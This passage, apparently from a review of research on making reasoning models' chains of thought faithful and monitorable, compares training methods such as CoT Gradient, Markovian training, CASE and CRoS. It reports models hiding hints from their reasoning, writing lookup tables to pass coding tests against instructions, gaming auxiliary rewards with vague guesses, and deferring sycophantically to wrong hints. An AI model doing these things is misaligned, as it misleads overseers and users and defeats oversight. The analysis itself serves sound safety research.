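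*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three quite different length penalties on three reasoning models. ThinkPrune cuts off responses at a fixed length, L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it, and the group length penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same question.

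They measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning on one case helps other language models predict the answer on a similar one. For example, the predictors might see a model's reasoning about one patient's risk of diabetes and then predict its answer for a patient who differs only in genetic risk. The score is

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

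The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the gain from 38.4% to around 21%. But ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without reducing the gain, and the group length penalty shortened it by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Much of the loss came from models becoming less consistent, so that no explanation could have predicted their answers well. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training with one version of L1, it predicted diabetes in about half of its responses for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but the gain on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across all 15 settings, changes in the gain correlated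 more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning that something in the prompt had swayed the answer. Shortening the reasoning rarely made this much harder. The exception was the tightest L1 limit, on medical questions with a misleading remark about what most doctors or colleagues believed. Under that limit, Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before training.

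None of this measures surplus in Parekh and Goyal's sense, but it weakens the inference from their comparison, which shows only that ProFIL beats one length penalty on one set of problems. A different penalty, such as one that doesn't penalize short responses, might have done much better.

### Shorter reasoning and reasoning that matters

Developers can remove surplus text without training the model. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when a model had settled on its answer, then stopped the reasoning there. On competition mathematics, this cut reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of full reasoning's accuracy. Waiting for more confirmation from the probe cut tokens by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* reports that a similar method cut tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with about the same accuracy.

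Stopping early can lower the surplus ratio to zero, but it doesn't change whether the earlier reasoning caused the answer. If the model had already chosen its answer before writing the first four steps, cutting the steps after them doesn't make those four a cause of it. A lower surplus ratio is therefore no evidence that the model relies more on its reasoning to reach the answer. Stopping early may still help an overseer, who has less irrelevant text to search when reading four steps instead of ten.

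ProFIL changes the model, so it could also change how the earlier steps work, but its objective doesn't require this. A model that has computed its answer before it writes anything can pass the filter by writing one plausible sentence and stopping. The loan model that Arditi and colleagues trained could state that an applicant's expenses were too high and reject the applicant for being American, without writing any surplus reasoning.

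Parekh and Goyal did not test whether ProFIL increases causal reliance. Testing this would require altering the remaining text, as Scalena and colleagues did, and comparing how often the answer changes after ProFIL and after ordinary GRPO.

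## Blocking the path from prompt to answer during training

Most of the methods described so far change which rollouts training favours. Jia and colleagues generate rollouts, score them and compute advantages as GRPO normally does, but change how the update acts on the model's weights. They aim to keep the update from strengthening the direct route from the prompt to the answer, so that the model learns to take its answers from the reasoning. The method needs no judge, probe or forced answers, and a developer could combine it with an auxiliary reward.

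### Four changes to the update

The prompt can affect the answer directly through attention. When a language model processes the token at position i, it computes a score zᵢⱼ for each earlier position j. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses these weights to combine information from those positions.

GRPO first samples a rollout, then runs the model over the finished text again to compute the update. The *update mask* changes only this second pass:

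zᵢⱼ = −∞ for every answer token i and every prompt token j

An attention score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so the answer tokens get no information directly from the prompt. If the rollout has a positive advantage, the update trains the model to give that answer without attending directly to the prompt. The drawback is a mismatch between sampling and training, because the model could attend to the prompt when it generated the answer.

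The *gradient mask* avoids the mismatch. A gradient is the direction in which training changes the weights, and the training procedure finds it by working backwards from the loss. The gradient mask computes attention as usual but blocks this backward step between answer and prompt:

z̃ᵢⱼ = sg(Gᵢⱼzᵢⱼ) + (1 − Gᵢⱼ)zᵢⱼ

G is 1 for pairs of one answer token and one prompt token, and 0 for all others. The function sg ("stop gradient") leaves a number unchanged but makes the training procedure treat it as a constant. Answer tokens can still attend directly to prompt tokens, but the update doesn't reinforce those connections.

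*CoT Gradient* restricts the update by position. A model applies the same weights at every position in the text, and normally every position contributes to their update. Here only the chain of thought does:

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

X is the input to a layer, W its weights and b a constant. The mask m is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Suppose a weight of 2 has an input of 3 at a reasoning position and 5 at an answer position. The outputs are 6 and 10 with or without CoT Gradient. If the loss were their sum, the weight's gradient would be 3 + 5 = 8 without CoT Gradient and 3 with it. The answer still affects the update, but only through the reasoning positions it depends on.

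*FACT*, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, makes the prompt less dependable. It looks for a small change to the prompt's internal representation that raises the loss as much as possible:

δ* = ε × sign(∇_δ L)

L is the update loss and ε sets the size of the change. The procedure adds δ* to the prompt's representation and updates the model on the disturbed version. A model that takes its answer from fine details of the prompt should do badly on this version and learn to depend on those details less. However, the reasoning tokens are computed from the same disturbed prompt, so FACT, unlike the two masks, doesn't target only the direct route from prompt to answer.

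| Method | What it changes | Extra computation grows with | Extra memory grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Attention from answer to prompt | s²nL | s²nL |
| Gradient mask | Gradient through that attention | s²nL | s²nL |
| CoT Gradient | Positions that update the weights | sd²L | sdL |
| FACT | The prompt's representation | (L − ℓ)sd² | pd |

In the table, s is the text length in tokens, n the number of attention heads, L the number of layers, d the activation width, ℓ the layer where FACT intervenes and p presumably the prompt length. The two masks need the full grid of attention scores, which efficient attention software avoids storing and which grows with the square of the text length. A prompt and response could total up to 1,024 tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 11,024 in the DAPO-Math experiment, where the grid could therefore be about 116 times as large. Jia and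 colleagues found both masks infeasible for DAPO-Math and tested only CoT Gradient there.

When masks block all attention from the answer to the prompt, information from the prompt has to pass through the reasoning positions, but the model still doesn't have to write it down. The model attends to the prompt when it computes its activations at each reasoning token, so those activations can hold information that the words don't express. In the biology example, the answer could get the professor's choice from the activations at the word "therefore".

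### Measuring where the answer came from

Three kinds of measure track the effect of training. The first is the entropy H_q(A | C), which tests sufficiency by having a separate reference model q predict A from C.

The second kind uses attention masks as a test. It compares the normal distribution of answers with the distribution when the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, or can't attend to the reasoning:

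KL-DE = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

KL is the same divergence as in the formula for CIR. A high KL-DE suggests that the prompt affects the answer directly, and a high KL-Nec suggests that the answer causally depends on the reasoning.

The third kind asks how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's representation. If gₜ is the size of the gradient at token t, then

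prompt share = sum of gₜ over the prompt ÷ sum of gₜ over all tokens

reasoning share = sum of gₜ over the reasoning ÷ sum of gₜ over all tokens

If the sums are 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer, the prompt share is 0.2 and the reasoning share is 0.6. The text of the reasoning stays fixed, so the prompt share also includes information that KL-DE misses because it travels through the activations at reasoning positions. A weakness is that the shares add up over tokens, so a longer chain of thought can have a larger share even if each token matters little.

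To validate these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four frontier models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgement rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on entropy and both gradient shares. On KL-Nec, the distilled model scored as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant. Comparing only two models is weak validation even for the measures that ranked them correctly, since a random measure would do so half the time.

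The researchers attribute the reversal to an unspecified bias in KL-Nec. The choice of test cases may explain it. The hint had changed the answer in every case, and the hint stays in the prompt when the mask hides the reasoning. Suppose both models give the hinted answer a probability of 0.99 after reasoning. If hiding the reasoning lowers this to 0.9 for one model and 0.2 for the other, KL-Nec is about 0.07 for the first and 1.54 for the second. A model that follows hints readily would get the low score even if its reasoning discussed them openly.

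KL-DE has a different problem. When the model is almost certain of its answer without the mask, KL-DE is roughly −ln q, where q is the probability of the same answer under the mask. So it is 4.6 if q falls to 1 in 100 and 9.2 if q falls to 1 in 10,000, even though the model has abandoned its answer in both cases. On one model trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell irregularly with the entropy of the answer, while the prompt share changed much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient shares, which they describe as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

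### A hint that is usually right

The first experiment trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a line such as "A Stanford professor guessed 48", and the guess was right 75% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying the guess.

Ordinary GRPO produced a model that did roughly this. Overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the model followed wrong hints more and more often as training went on, while its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. All four interventions increased how often the reasoning contained that number. Most of them also levelled off near 75% accuracy, so they mostly exposed the shortcut without removing it. With CoT Gradient, however, accuracy on problems with wrong hints was well above that of ordinary GRPO and the other three methods, so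 it seems to have partly taught the model to do the sum.

Counting responses that contain the hinted number is a loose test of openness. When the professor is right, a model that works out the answer for itself will write the same number. A second test is more informative because it changes the hint and looks at the answer. The researchers flipped the hint's sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number, either in the prompt or in the chain of thought, and measured the shift in the answer's distribution:

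score = (shift from changing the reasoning − shift from changing the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two shifts)

If changing the number in the reasoning shifts the answer by 0.6 and changing it in the prompt shifts it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the prompt has the larger effect. Under ordinary GRPO, the score became increasingly negative as training continued. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero for all three kinds of change, and with FACT it improved less evenly. A score near zero means the prompt still influences the answer about as much as the reasoning does, but these results are direct evidence that the update changed what the answers depended on.

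None of the four methods rewards mentioning the hint, so it is less obvious why this leads a model to write it down. A likely explanation is that the update teaches the model to take its answer from the reasoning. Rollouts whose reasoning contains the useful number would then be right more often, and the ordinary outcome reward would reinforce them.

### Shortcuts that continued in the open

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B received a faulty program and a set of tests, and earned its reward by returning code that passed those tests. It could fix the program or write a *lookup table*, which pairs each test input with its expected output. A lookup table passes the visible tests but fails on new inputs. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, the prompt includes an instruction not to do this.

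Every version of the model still learned to cheat. The pass rate on visible tests approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. The model's reasoning almost never showed the table after ordinary GRPO, but showed it much more often after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT. CoT Gradient was the most stable of the three, and a language model judge found that the model trained with it came close to full disclosure when it cheated. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern.

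The gradient mask failed here, and the model's reasoning mentioned copying test cases no more often than under ordinary GRPO. This may be because the model could already copy test cases from a prompt. The gradient mask stops training from building new attention connections between prompt and answer, but it leaves existing ones intact. The update mask removes those existing connections during the update, and CoT Gradient prevents the answer positions from changing the weights at all.

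The "disclosure" is also limited here. In the printed example from CoT Gradient, the reasoning contains a list of some inputs that the old program doesn't handle, followed by the lookup table, which is presented as a "corrected version". Nothing in the reasoning identifies the table as a way of passing the tests without fixing the program. The full table also appears in the answer, so an overseer could have found it there. The experiment shows that the method can move a shortcut into the reasoning, which would matter more for shortcuts that can't be seen in the final output.

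The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to hints that were absent from training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math problems without hints, using either ordinary GRPO or CoT Gradient, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Accuracy without hints was the same for both methods, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often.

Among responses that followed a wrong hint, explicit and implicit mentions of the hint both became rarer as ordinary GRPO continued. With CoT Gradient, explicit mentions held steady and implicit ones rose to about 90%. The explicit figure is better evidence of openness, because in the arithmetic experiment an implicit mention meant only that the hinted value appeared in the reasoning. If the same definition applies here, any response that follows the hint and states its answer before the end of its reasoning would count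 as an implicit mention. CoT Gradient therefore seems to have done more to keep the model from becoming less open about following hints than to make it more open.

The shortcuts in all three experiments were also hard to use without writing them down. A model that can't read 48 from the prompt has to include the number in its reasoning, and a lookup table takes even more text. The loan model that Arditi and colleagues trained only needed to convey the applicant's nationality, which it could do with a phrase such as "minor concern". Blocking the direct route would make its decisions depend more on such phrases without making it mention nationality.

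### Answering without the question

A stricter approach removes the question before the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have the model write a short chain of thought from the question and then predict the answer from that text alone. They call this *Markovian* training, after processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. With an attention mask, the activations computed for the reasoning can still carry extra information about the question to the answer. Markovian training prevents this because the model processes the reasoning afresh, so its activations contain only what the text conveys about the question.

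The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the starting model, which writes its own reasoning, CoT′:

reward = ln π(correct answer | CoT) − ln π′(correct answer | CoT′)

If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen one gives it 0.1, the reward is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79. The trained model uses the same weights to write the reasoning and predict the answer, so each update makes useful reasoning more likely and also makes the model better at predicting the answer from its reasoning. A penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model might write, to discourage the trained model from developing a private code.

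The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for a model trained the same way but with the question still visible when it answers.

| Task | Before training | Markovian | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
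| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with most of the drop on MMLU. There, the reasoning had to fit everything needed for the answer, including the options, into 150 tokens. Reasoning written under this constraint restates the facts it uses. In one sample, the model writes that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, before it divides and subtracts.

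Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting tokens, scrambling characters, changing digits or cutting off either end. The Markovian model usually lost more accuracy than the model that also had the question in its context. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on GSM8K, but on addition the Markovian model lost 1.5 points less. As Viteri and colleagues argue, the larger losses are evidence of stronger causal reliance on the reasoning. But much of the difference follows from the set-up, because only the other model still has the question when the reasoning is destroyed. The test doesn't show whether Markovian training would make a model use its reasoning if the question were back in its context.

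The trained model's reasoning also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, a much weaker model that is unlikely to decode hidden messages. This suggests the reasoning isn't a private code, but it could still have been written after the fact, since a text that ends "The answer is 761" helps any reader. Viteri and colleagues concede that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification. They don't claim full faithfulness, and the method guarantees only that the reasoning is sufficient to predict the answer.

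### Keeping the mask on after training

Markovian training removes the question altogether, and the models that Jia and colleagues trained run with ordinary attention once training is over. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, take a middle course, in which the question stays in place but the answer tokens can't attend to it, even in normal use. Before adding this mask, they fine-tune the model on four sets of examples, without reinforcement learning:

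- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers;
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model must then give;
- questions with an added line in which an MIT professor favours a wrong option, followed by the original reasoning and answer;
- reasoning and answers with the question removed.

The first set trains the model on both the reasoning and the answer. The others train it only on the answer, so that it learns to follow a given argument without learning to write bad ones. The second set has the same drawback as the training by Akter and colleagues, because it teaches the model to accept a wrong argument it might otherwise correct.

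Four tests measure faithfulness. Two come from Lanham and colleagues: replacing the reasoning with dots, and cutting it short. The others swap in reasoning for a different answer, or keep the reasoning and swap the question. In the last test a change of answer is a bad sign, so the combined score is

score = (dots × cutting × swapped reasoning × (1 − swapped question))^(1/4)

CASE had the highest combined score in all twelve pairings of three models with four datasets. It beat the best competing method in each pairing by an average of 37%, with almost the same accuracy. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, show which part of the method was responsible for the improvement.

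| Version | Accuracy | Dots | Cutting | Swapped reasoning | Swapped question | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

The mask accounts for nearly all of the gain. In seven of the twelve combinations, training without the mask left the combined score below the original model's. This training made the answers follow swapped reasoning more and swapped questions less, so it had some effect on causal reliance, but it did little to stop the model from answering early.

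The mask's effect on the first two tests is close to automatic. For multiple-choice questions, it hides the question and leaves the options visible. When dots also replace the reasoning, the model has little information, and guessing at random among four options would change the answer 75% of the time. The 63.6% rate therefore reflects what the model can see more than what it has learned. The mask is still useful because a developer who keeps it on gets a model whose answers depend on what happens at the reasoning positions. It adds little running time, taking 4.55 seconds per question compared with 3.14 for the original model.

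It is unclear how much information about the question still bypasses the written reasoning through the activations, but results from StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, suggest that a good deal can. Wang and colleagues normally hid only 80% of each StrategyQA question, because the model has to know which claim it is judging. When they hid the whole question from Llama's answer tokens and then swapped it for another without changing the reasoning text, the answer changed 65.0% of the time, compared with 22.6% after the same training without a mask. Guessing would change the answer about half the time, so unless many replies were unreadable, the new question was probably reaching the answer through the activations at the reasoning positions. Even with the usual 80% hidden, swapping the question changed 48.0% of Llama's answers, compared with 38.2% in the original model.

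Deleting the question before the model answers, as in Markovian training, would block this route. Wang and colleagues tried this with their trained model on ARC-Easy and report a combined score of 0.374, compared with 0.646 with the mask. But when dots replaced the reasoning, the model still gave the same answer 63% of the time, which it could hardly have done if it saw neither the question nor the reasoning. Wang and colleagues may have put the question back for the tests, in which case the results don't show that masking is better than deletion.

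### Rewarding the tokens that the answer needs

A reward can also be based on attention. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) tests how much each rollout's answer depends on its reasoning tokens. It first reduces attention to all of these tokens by adding a negative number to their attention scores, which cuts their attention weight relative to other tokens by a factor of about 55. It then adjusts these numbers over 200 steps to restore the probability of the answer, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Tokens whose attention must be restored are *salient*, meaning that the answer depends on them, while tokens that can stay suppressed are probably filler.

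The average over the reasoning becomes an auxiliary reward, which GRPO adds to an outcome reward of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The formula in the paper divides each adjusted value by its starting value, so a token that stays suppressed scores 1 and one that is fully restored scores 0. Taken literally, the formula would reward reasoning that the answer doesn't need. Höth and colleagues describe a reward for reasoning that the answer does need, and their results fit that description better, so the printed formula probably reverses the scale.

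They trained Llama 3.2 3B with and without the extra reward and tested it on 1,000 problems from each of two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the average chain of thought shrank by 44%, from 186.6 tokens to 104.4, while the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts was nearly unchanged, going from 90.0% to 89.6%. The share of the text made up of numbers rose from 11.4% to 16.8%. On MMLU, the reasoning shrank by 46%, also without a loss of accuracy, but its mix of words hardly changed.

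Shorter reasoning is expected when the reward is averaged over tokens, because deleting a filler token raises the average even if the rest of the text works exactly as before. As with ProFIL, the result leaves open whether the answer depends more on the remaining text. Höth and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested faithfulness and that salience is necessary for it but not sufficient. They also suspect that the reward discourages self-correction. Once a model has corrected a calculation, its answer no longer depends on the sentence that pointed out the mistake, although an overseer might want to read that sentence.

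## Scrambling the order of steps, and what it showed about other rewards

Several of the auxiliary rewards for causal reliance are computed by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues object that the damage also changes the information the reasoning contains. Cutting a chain of thought short removes facts, and inserting a mistake adds a false one. A model might therefore earn the reward by writing less, or by no longer correcting mistakes, without relying on its reasoning any more than before. Yu and colleagues' alternative, CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs), keeps every step and changes only the order.

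### Scoring a scrambled chain

CRoS treats each non-empty line as a step and shuffles the steps into two random orders. To make sure that a shuffle is thorough enough, it uses Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of steps still in their original order − pairs now reversed) ÷ total pairs

The original order has a τ of 1, a complete reversal has a τ of −1, and CRoS searches for shuffles with a τ of 0.3 or less. Four steps make six pairs. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 reverses only one of them, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67, which is too high. The order 2, 4, 1, 3 reverses three pairs, so τ is 0 and the shuffle qualifies.

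A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the question with each version of the reasoning. Let ℓ be the average log-probability that this copy gives to the tokens of the rollout's own answer:

F = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(scrambled orders)

Suppose ℓ is −0.1 for the original and −0.9 and −1.3 for the two shuffles. The shuffles average −1.1, so F is −0.1 − (−1.1) = 1.0, which means scrambling made each answer token about 2.7 times less likely on average.

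F varies a lot between questions, so CRoS ranks the correct rollouts in each group by F, from lowest to highest, and rewards the rank:

extra reward = 0.3 × [2 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number correct − 1) − 1]

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, with F values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4. Their rank scores (the part in brackets) are −1, 0 and 1, so their total rewards are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting. The wrong rollouts get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +0.64, +1.23 and +1.83 for the correct rollouts and −0.74 for the wrong ones. All three correct rollouts have positive advantages, and the one whose answer depended most on the order of its steps has the largest.

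The ranking has a stronger effect on easy questions. If all eight rollouts are correct, outcome rewards alone give them advantages of zero. With CRoS, the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the 0.3. Training then makes half of the correct rollouts less likely, even if their F values are almost the same as the others'.

The method nevertheless needs the ranking. Using F itself as the extra reward, at a weight of 1, gave an average accuracy of 34.5% across five difficulty levels, below the 38.0% from outcome rewards alone. Using the ranking at the same weight gave 39.8%, and lowering its weight to 0.3 gave 41.3%.

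### Six rewards on one model

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. In one, the model answers questions about networks of siblings, friends and colleagues, and in the other it fills in the missing numbers in a grid with known row and column totals. Each puzzle has only one correct answer, so the model can't switch from one correct answer to another.

They compared CRoS with outcome rewards alone and with four other auxiliary rewards. *Early answering* cuts the reasoning off at five points, makes the model answer at each, and rewards the share of those answers that differ from the final one. *Adding mistakes* inserts a wrong conclusion at five points and rewards the share of answers that change. The other two were the Stanford team's CIR, which tracks the answer's probability as the reasoning is cut, and SR, which checks whether a reader needs the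 question. Only correct responses could receive any of the auxiliary rewards.

The table gives accuracy on 500 logic and number puzzles of five kinds not used in training, the average length of the reasoning, and the hint acknowledgement rate.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% |
| Outcome reward only | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
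| + early answering | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% |
| + CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% |
| + adding mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% |
| + SR | 43.8% | not given | 13.3% |
| + CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

CRoS's lead in accuracy is less secure than it looks. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with 2,500 problems, its lead over outcome rewards alone shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3 (44.9% against 43.6%). SR fell to 40.6%. With the larger Gemma 3 12B, CRoS averaged 53.6% across difficulty levels and outcome rewards alone averaged 50.6%, but they did not run the hint test on that model.

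Yu and colleagues also report that CRoS improved reasoning, based on a judge model that checked whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was itself correct. With one attempt per problem, the answer and the reasoning were both correct in 19.4% of responses for CRoS, 18.8% for outcome rewards and 15.3% for the base model. Each figure is about 42% of that model's accuracy in the same test (45.8%, 44.2% and 36.0%). CRoS therefore produced more correct answers, but those answers were no more likely to have correct reasoning.

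### How models gamed the other rewards

The early answering and CIR rewards produced reasoning less than a fifth as long as outcome rewards alone did, and the reasoning was also less useful. A judge model rated 52% of steps as informative after training with outcome rewards alone, 41% with early answering and 31% with CIR. With early answering, 27% of chains explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 30% for CIR and 74% for CRoS.

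Guessing can earn either reward. Suppose a model works through a problem and settles on its answer 40% of the way through. Early answering cuts at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so only the first two forced answers differ from the final one, and the extra reward is 0.4. A model that writes something vague and guesses among four options will give a different forced answer about three-quarters of the time. If its final guess happens to be right, it earns about 0.75. The outcome reward still favours solving the problem, but among correct rollouts the lucky guess scores higher. (Progressive confidence shaping also cuts the reasoning short, but it pays for forced answers that become correct, so vague text should earn less.)

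This collapse doesn't always happen. When Yu and colleagues trained only on the number grids, the CIR reward scored 43.4% on the unfamiliar puzzles, well above the 39.2% for outcome rewards alone and close to the 45.0% for CRoS. The Stanford team's CIR training kept accuracy steady, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that longer reasoning tended to have higher CIR. The models' starting points may explain the difference. The Stanford team limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens, and many of their models' chains were already short and vague, so CIR could hardly rise without new content. Gemma's chains were much longer at the start, so there was content to remove.

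The other rewards also had a weight of 1, while CRoS had a weight of 0.3. Yu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by giving CIR the same ranking and weight as CRoS. CIR's average accuracy was 34.1%, still far below the 41.3% for CRoS. They didn't repeat the hint test with these settings, so the weight may account for some of the gap on that test.

CRoS also differs in testing a frozen copy of the model, so only a change in the text can raise the score. Early answering and adding mistakes test the model being trained, which can raise its score by getting worse at answering from partial or damaged text. Yu and colleagues credit the scrambling for their better results, but the frozen copy may have helped too. Scoring early answering with a frozen copy would show how much it matters.

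Adding mistakes had a different side effect. The share of chains with words such as "wait" or "actually", which often mark a correction, fell from 18% under outcome rewards to 12%. On Countdown, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%, while CRoS kept it at 74%. One would expect this from rewarding a model for being misled. A developer couldn't easily fix it by exempting honest corrections, because a judge can't reliably tell them apart from cases where the model ignores its text, as Jia and Mu found.

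Altering the text can change how a model uses it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in writing, then changed a digit in one step. On average, the next number followed the altered digit only 39.3% of the time. When they let the model continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 cases they labelled by hand, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. When they made the same change inside the network instead of in the text, the model mostly followed the altered digit if the change was in the middle layers, but mostly kept its original result if the change was in earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model's early layers detect the inconsistency and its later layers then rely on other information. If so, a model may normally use a step but stop using it once someone tampers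 with it. The same could happen with a scrambled chain, which looks at least as odd as a wrong digit.

Yu and colleagues argue that CRoS is less sensitive to the content of the text than early answering and adding mistakes are. They inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in the reasoning and recalculated each score. Early answering ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, adding mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54, and CRoS from 0.07 to 0.12. But the ranges aren't comparable, because the first two scores are shares of changed answers and the third is a difference in log-probability. Relative to its lowest value, CRoS varied slightly more than adding mistakes did. The early answering score should also change with the sentence's position, since a model given the answer in the first line can answer without the rest.

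### More open about hints, and more likely to follow them

The hint test used 27 kinds of problem and four sources for the hint: the grading code, the user, metadata, and supposedly unauthorised access. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the rate covers questions that the model had answered correctly before the hint changed its answer. CRoS had the highest rate for all four sources, from 13.0% for a user's suggestion to 65.0% for unauthorised access.

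The judge sometimes accepted vague phrases such as "the provided information", so Yu and colleagues also did a stricter count, which included only chains that matched a list of keywords naming the source of the hint. The average for CRoS fell to 26.0%, but the next best method, outcome rewards alone, averaged only 13.3%. The difference between the methods therefore doesn't depend on a lenient judge.

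In one example, the model had to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and the metadata gave a wrong answer, 0.24609375. The model trained with adding mistakes wrote the correct product, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but claimed that it equalled the number in the metadata. The CRoS model worked out the correct value, 0.234375, noted that the metadata had a different value, proposed to "recalculate to match the expected answer", and then also gave the wrong answer. A monitor could easily catch the CRoS model's response, but both responses give the user the wrong probability.

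The CRoS model was also the most likely to defer in this way. Yu and colleagues measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a suggested answer, across the same four kinds of hint. It was 0.106 for the base model, 0.139 after outcome rewards alone and 0.218 after CRoS.

If these figures are the shares of hints that the models followed, CRoS led the model to follow more hints without acknowledging them, even though it raised the acknowledgement rate. Out of 1,000 hints, the base model would follow 106 and acknowledge about 21, leaving about 85 unacknowledged. The CRoS model would follow 218 and acknowledge about 74, leaving about 144. These are rough estimates, because both rates are averages over different kinds of hint, but they show why a higher acknowledgement rate can be misleading when a model also follows more hints. In some of the extra cases, as with the coin flips, the model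 may be openly following a hint that it would previously have rejected.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the other rewards lowered acknowledgement partly by shortening the reasoning. The length penalties that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested rarely had this effect, which is a reason to doubt that length is the main cause. Where monitoring did get harder, the loss depended on how much the reasoning had shrunk rather than on its final length. Early answering and CIR shrank Gemma's reasoning by about three-quarters, which may be enough to matter. Both also rewarded the model for leaving out useful information, which includes hints. Length can't explain the other results, since outcome rewards alone produced the longest reasoning but slightly fewer acknowledgements than the base model.

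CRoS also made the model less likely to decline questions that have no answer. The refusal rate fell from 70.2% for the base model to 64.9% on AbstentionBench, and from 11.3% to 4.0% on the Impossible Test. Both final rates were the lowest of any model compared. On SelfAware, the rate fell from 51.3% to 47.1%, and only CIR was lower, at 46.1%. Outcome rewards alone also lowered all three rates, but by less. Every training question had a correct answer, so the training never rewarded the model for declining.

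Yu and colleagues think these drawbacks may be inherent to stronger causal reliance. A model that follows its reasoning closely will also follow a hint or made-up answer that it has written down. This is plausible, but CIR training raised sycophancy almost as much, to 0.191, and by their own account it exploits missing information instead of strengthening reliance. So the rise must have another cause in at least one of the two models.

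### Whether order shows reliance

CRoS doesn't directly test whether the trained model uses its reasoning. The frozen copy computes F from the text, so the score would be the same if the trained model wrote the same steps but had learned to answer straight from the prompt. This makes CRoS similar to a text-level objective, with the starting model as the reader. Measuring how the trained model's own answers change when its reasoning is altered would be a more direct test, but Yu and colleagues tested only accuracy, the quality of the reasoning and behaviour such as acknowledging hints.

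A model can also depend almost completely on its reasoning without depending on the order of the steps. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of three large models' reasoning and then made each model answer immediately. The table shows the models' accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Model | Original reasoning | Lines shuffled | No reasoning |
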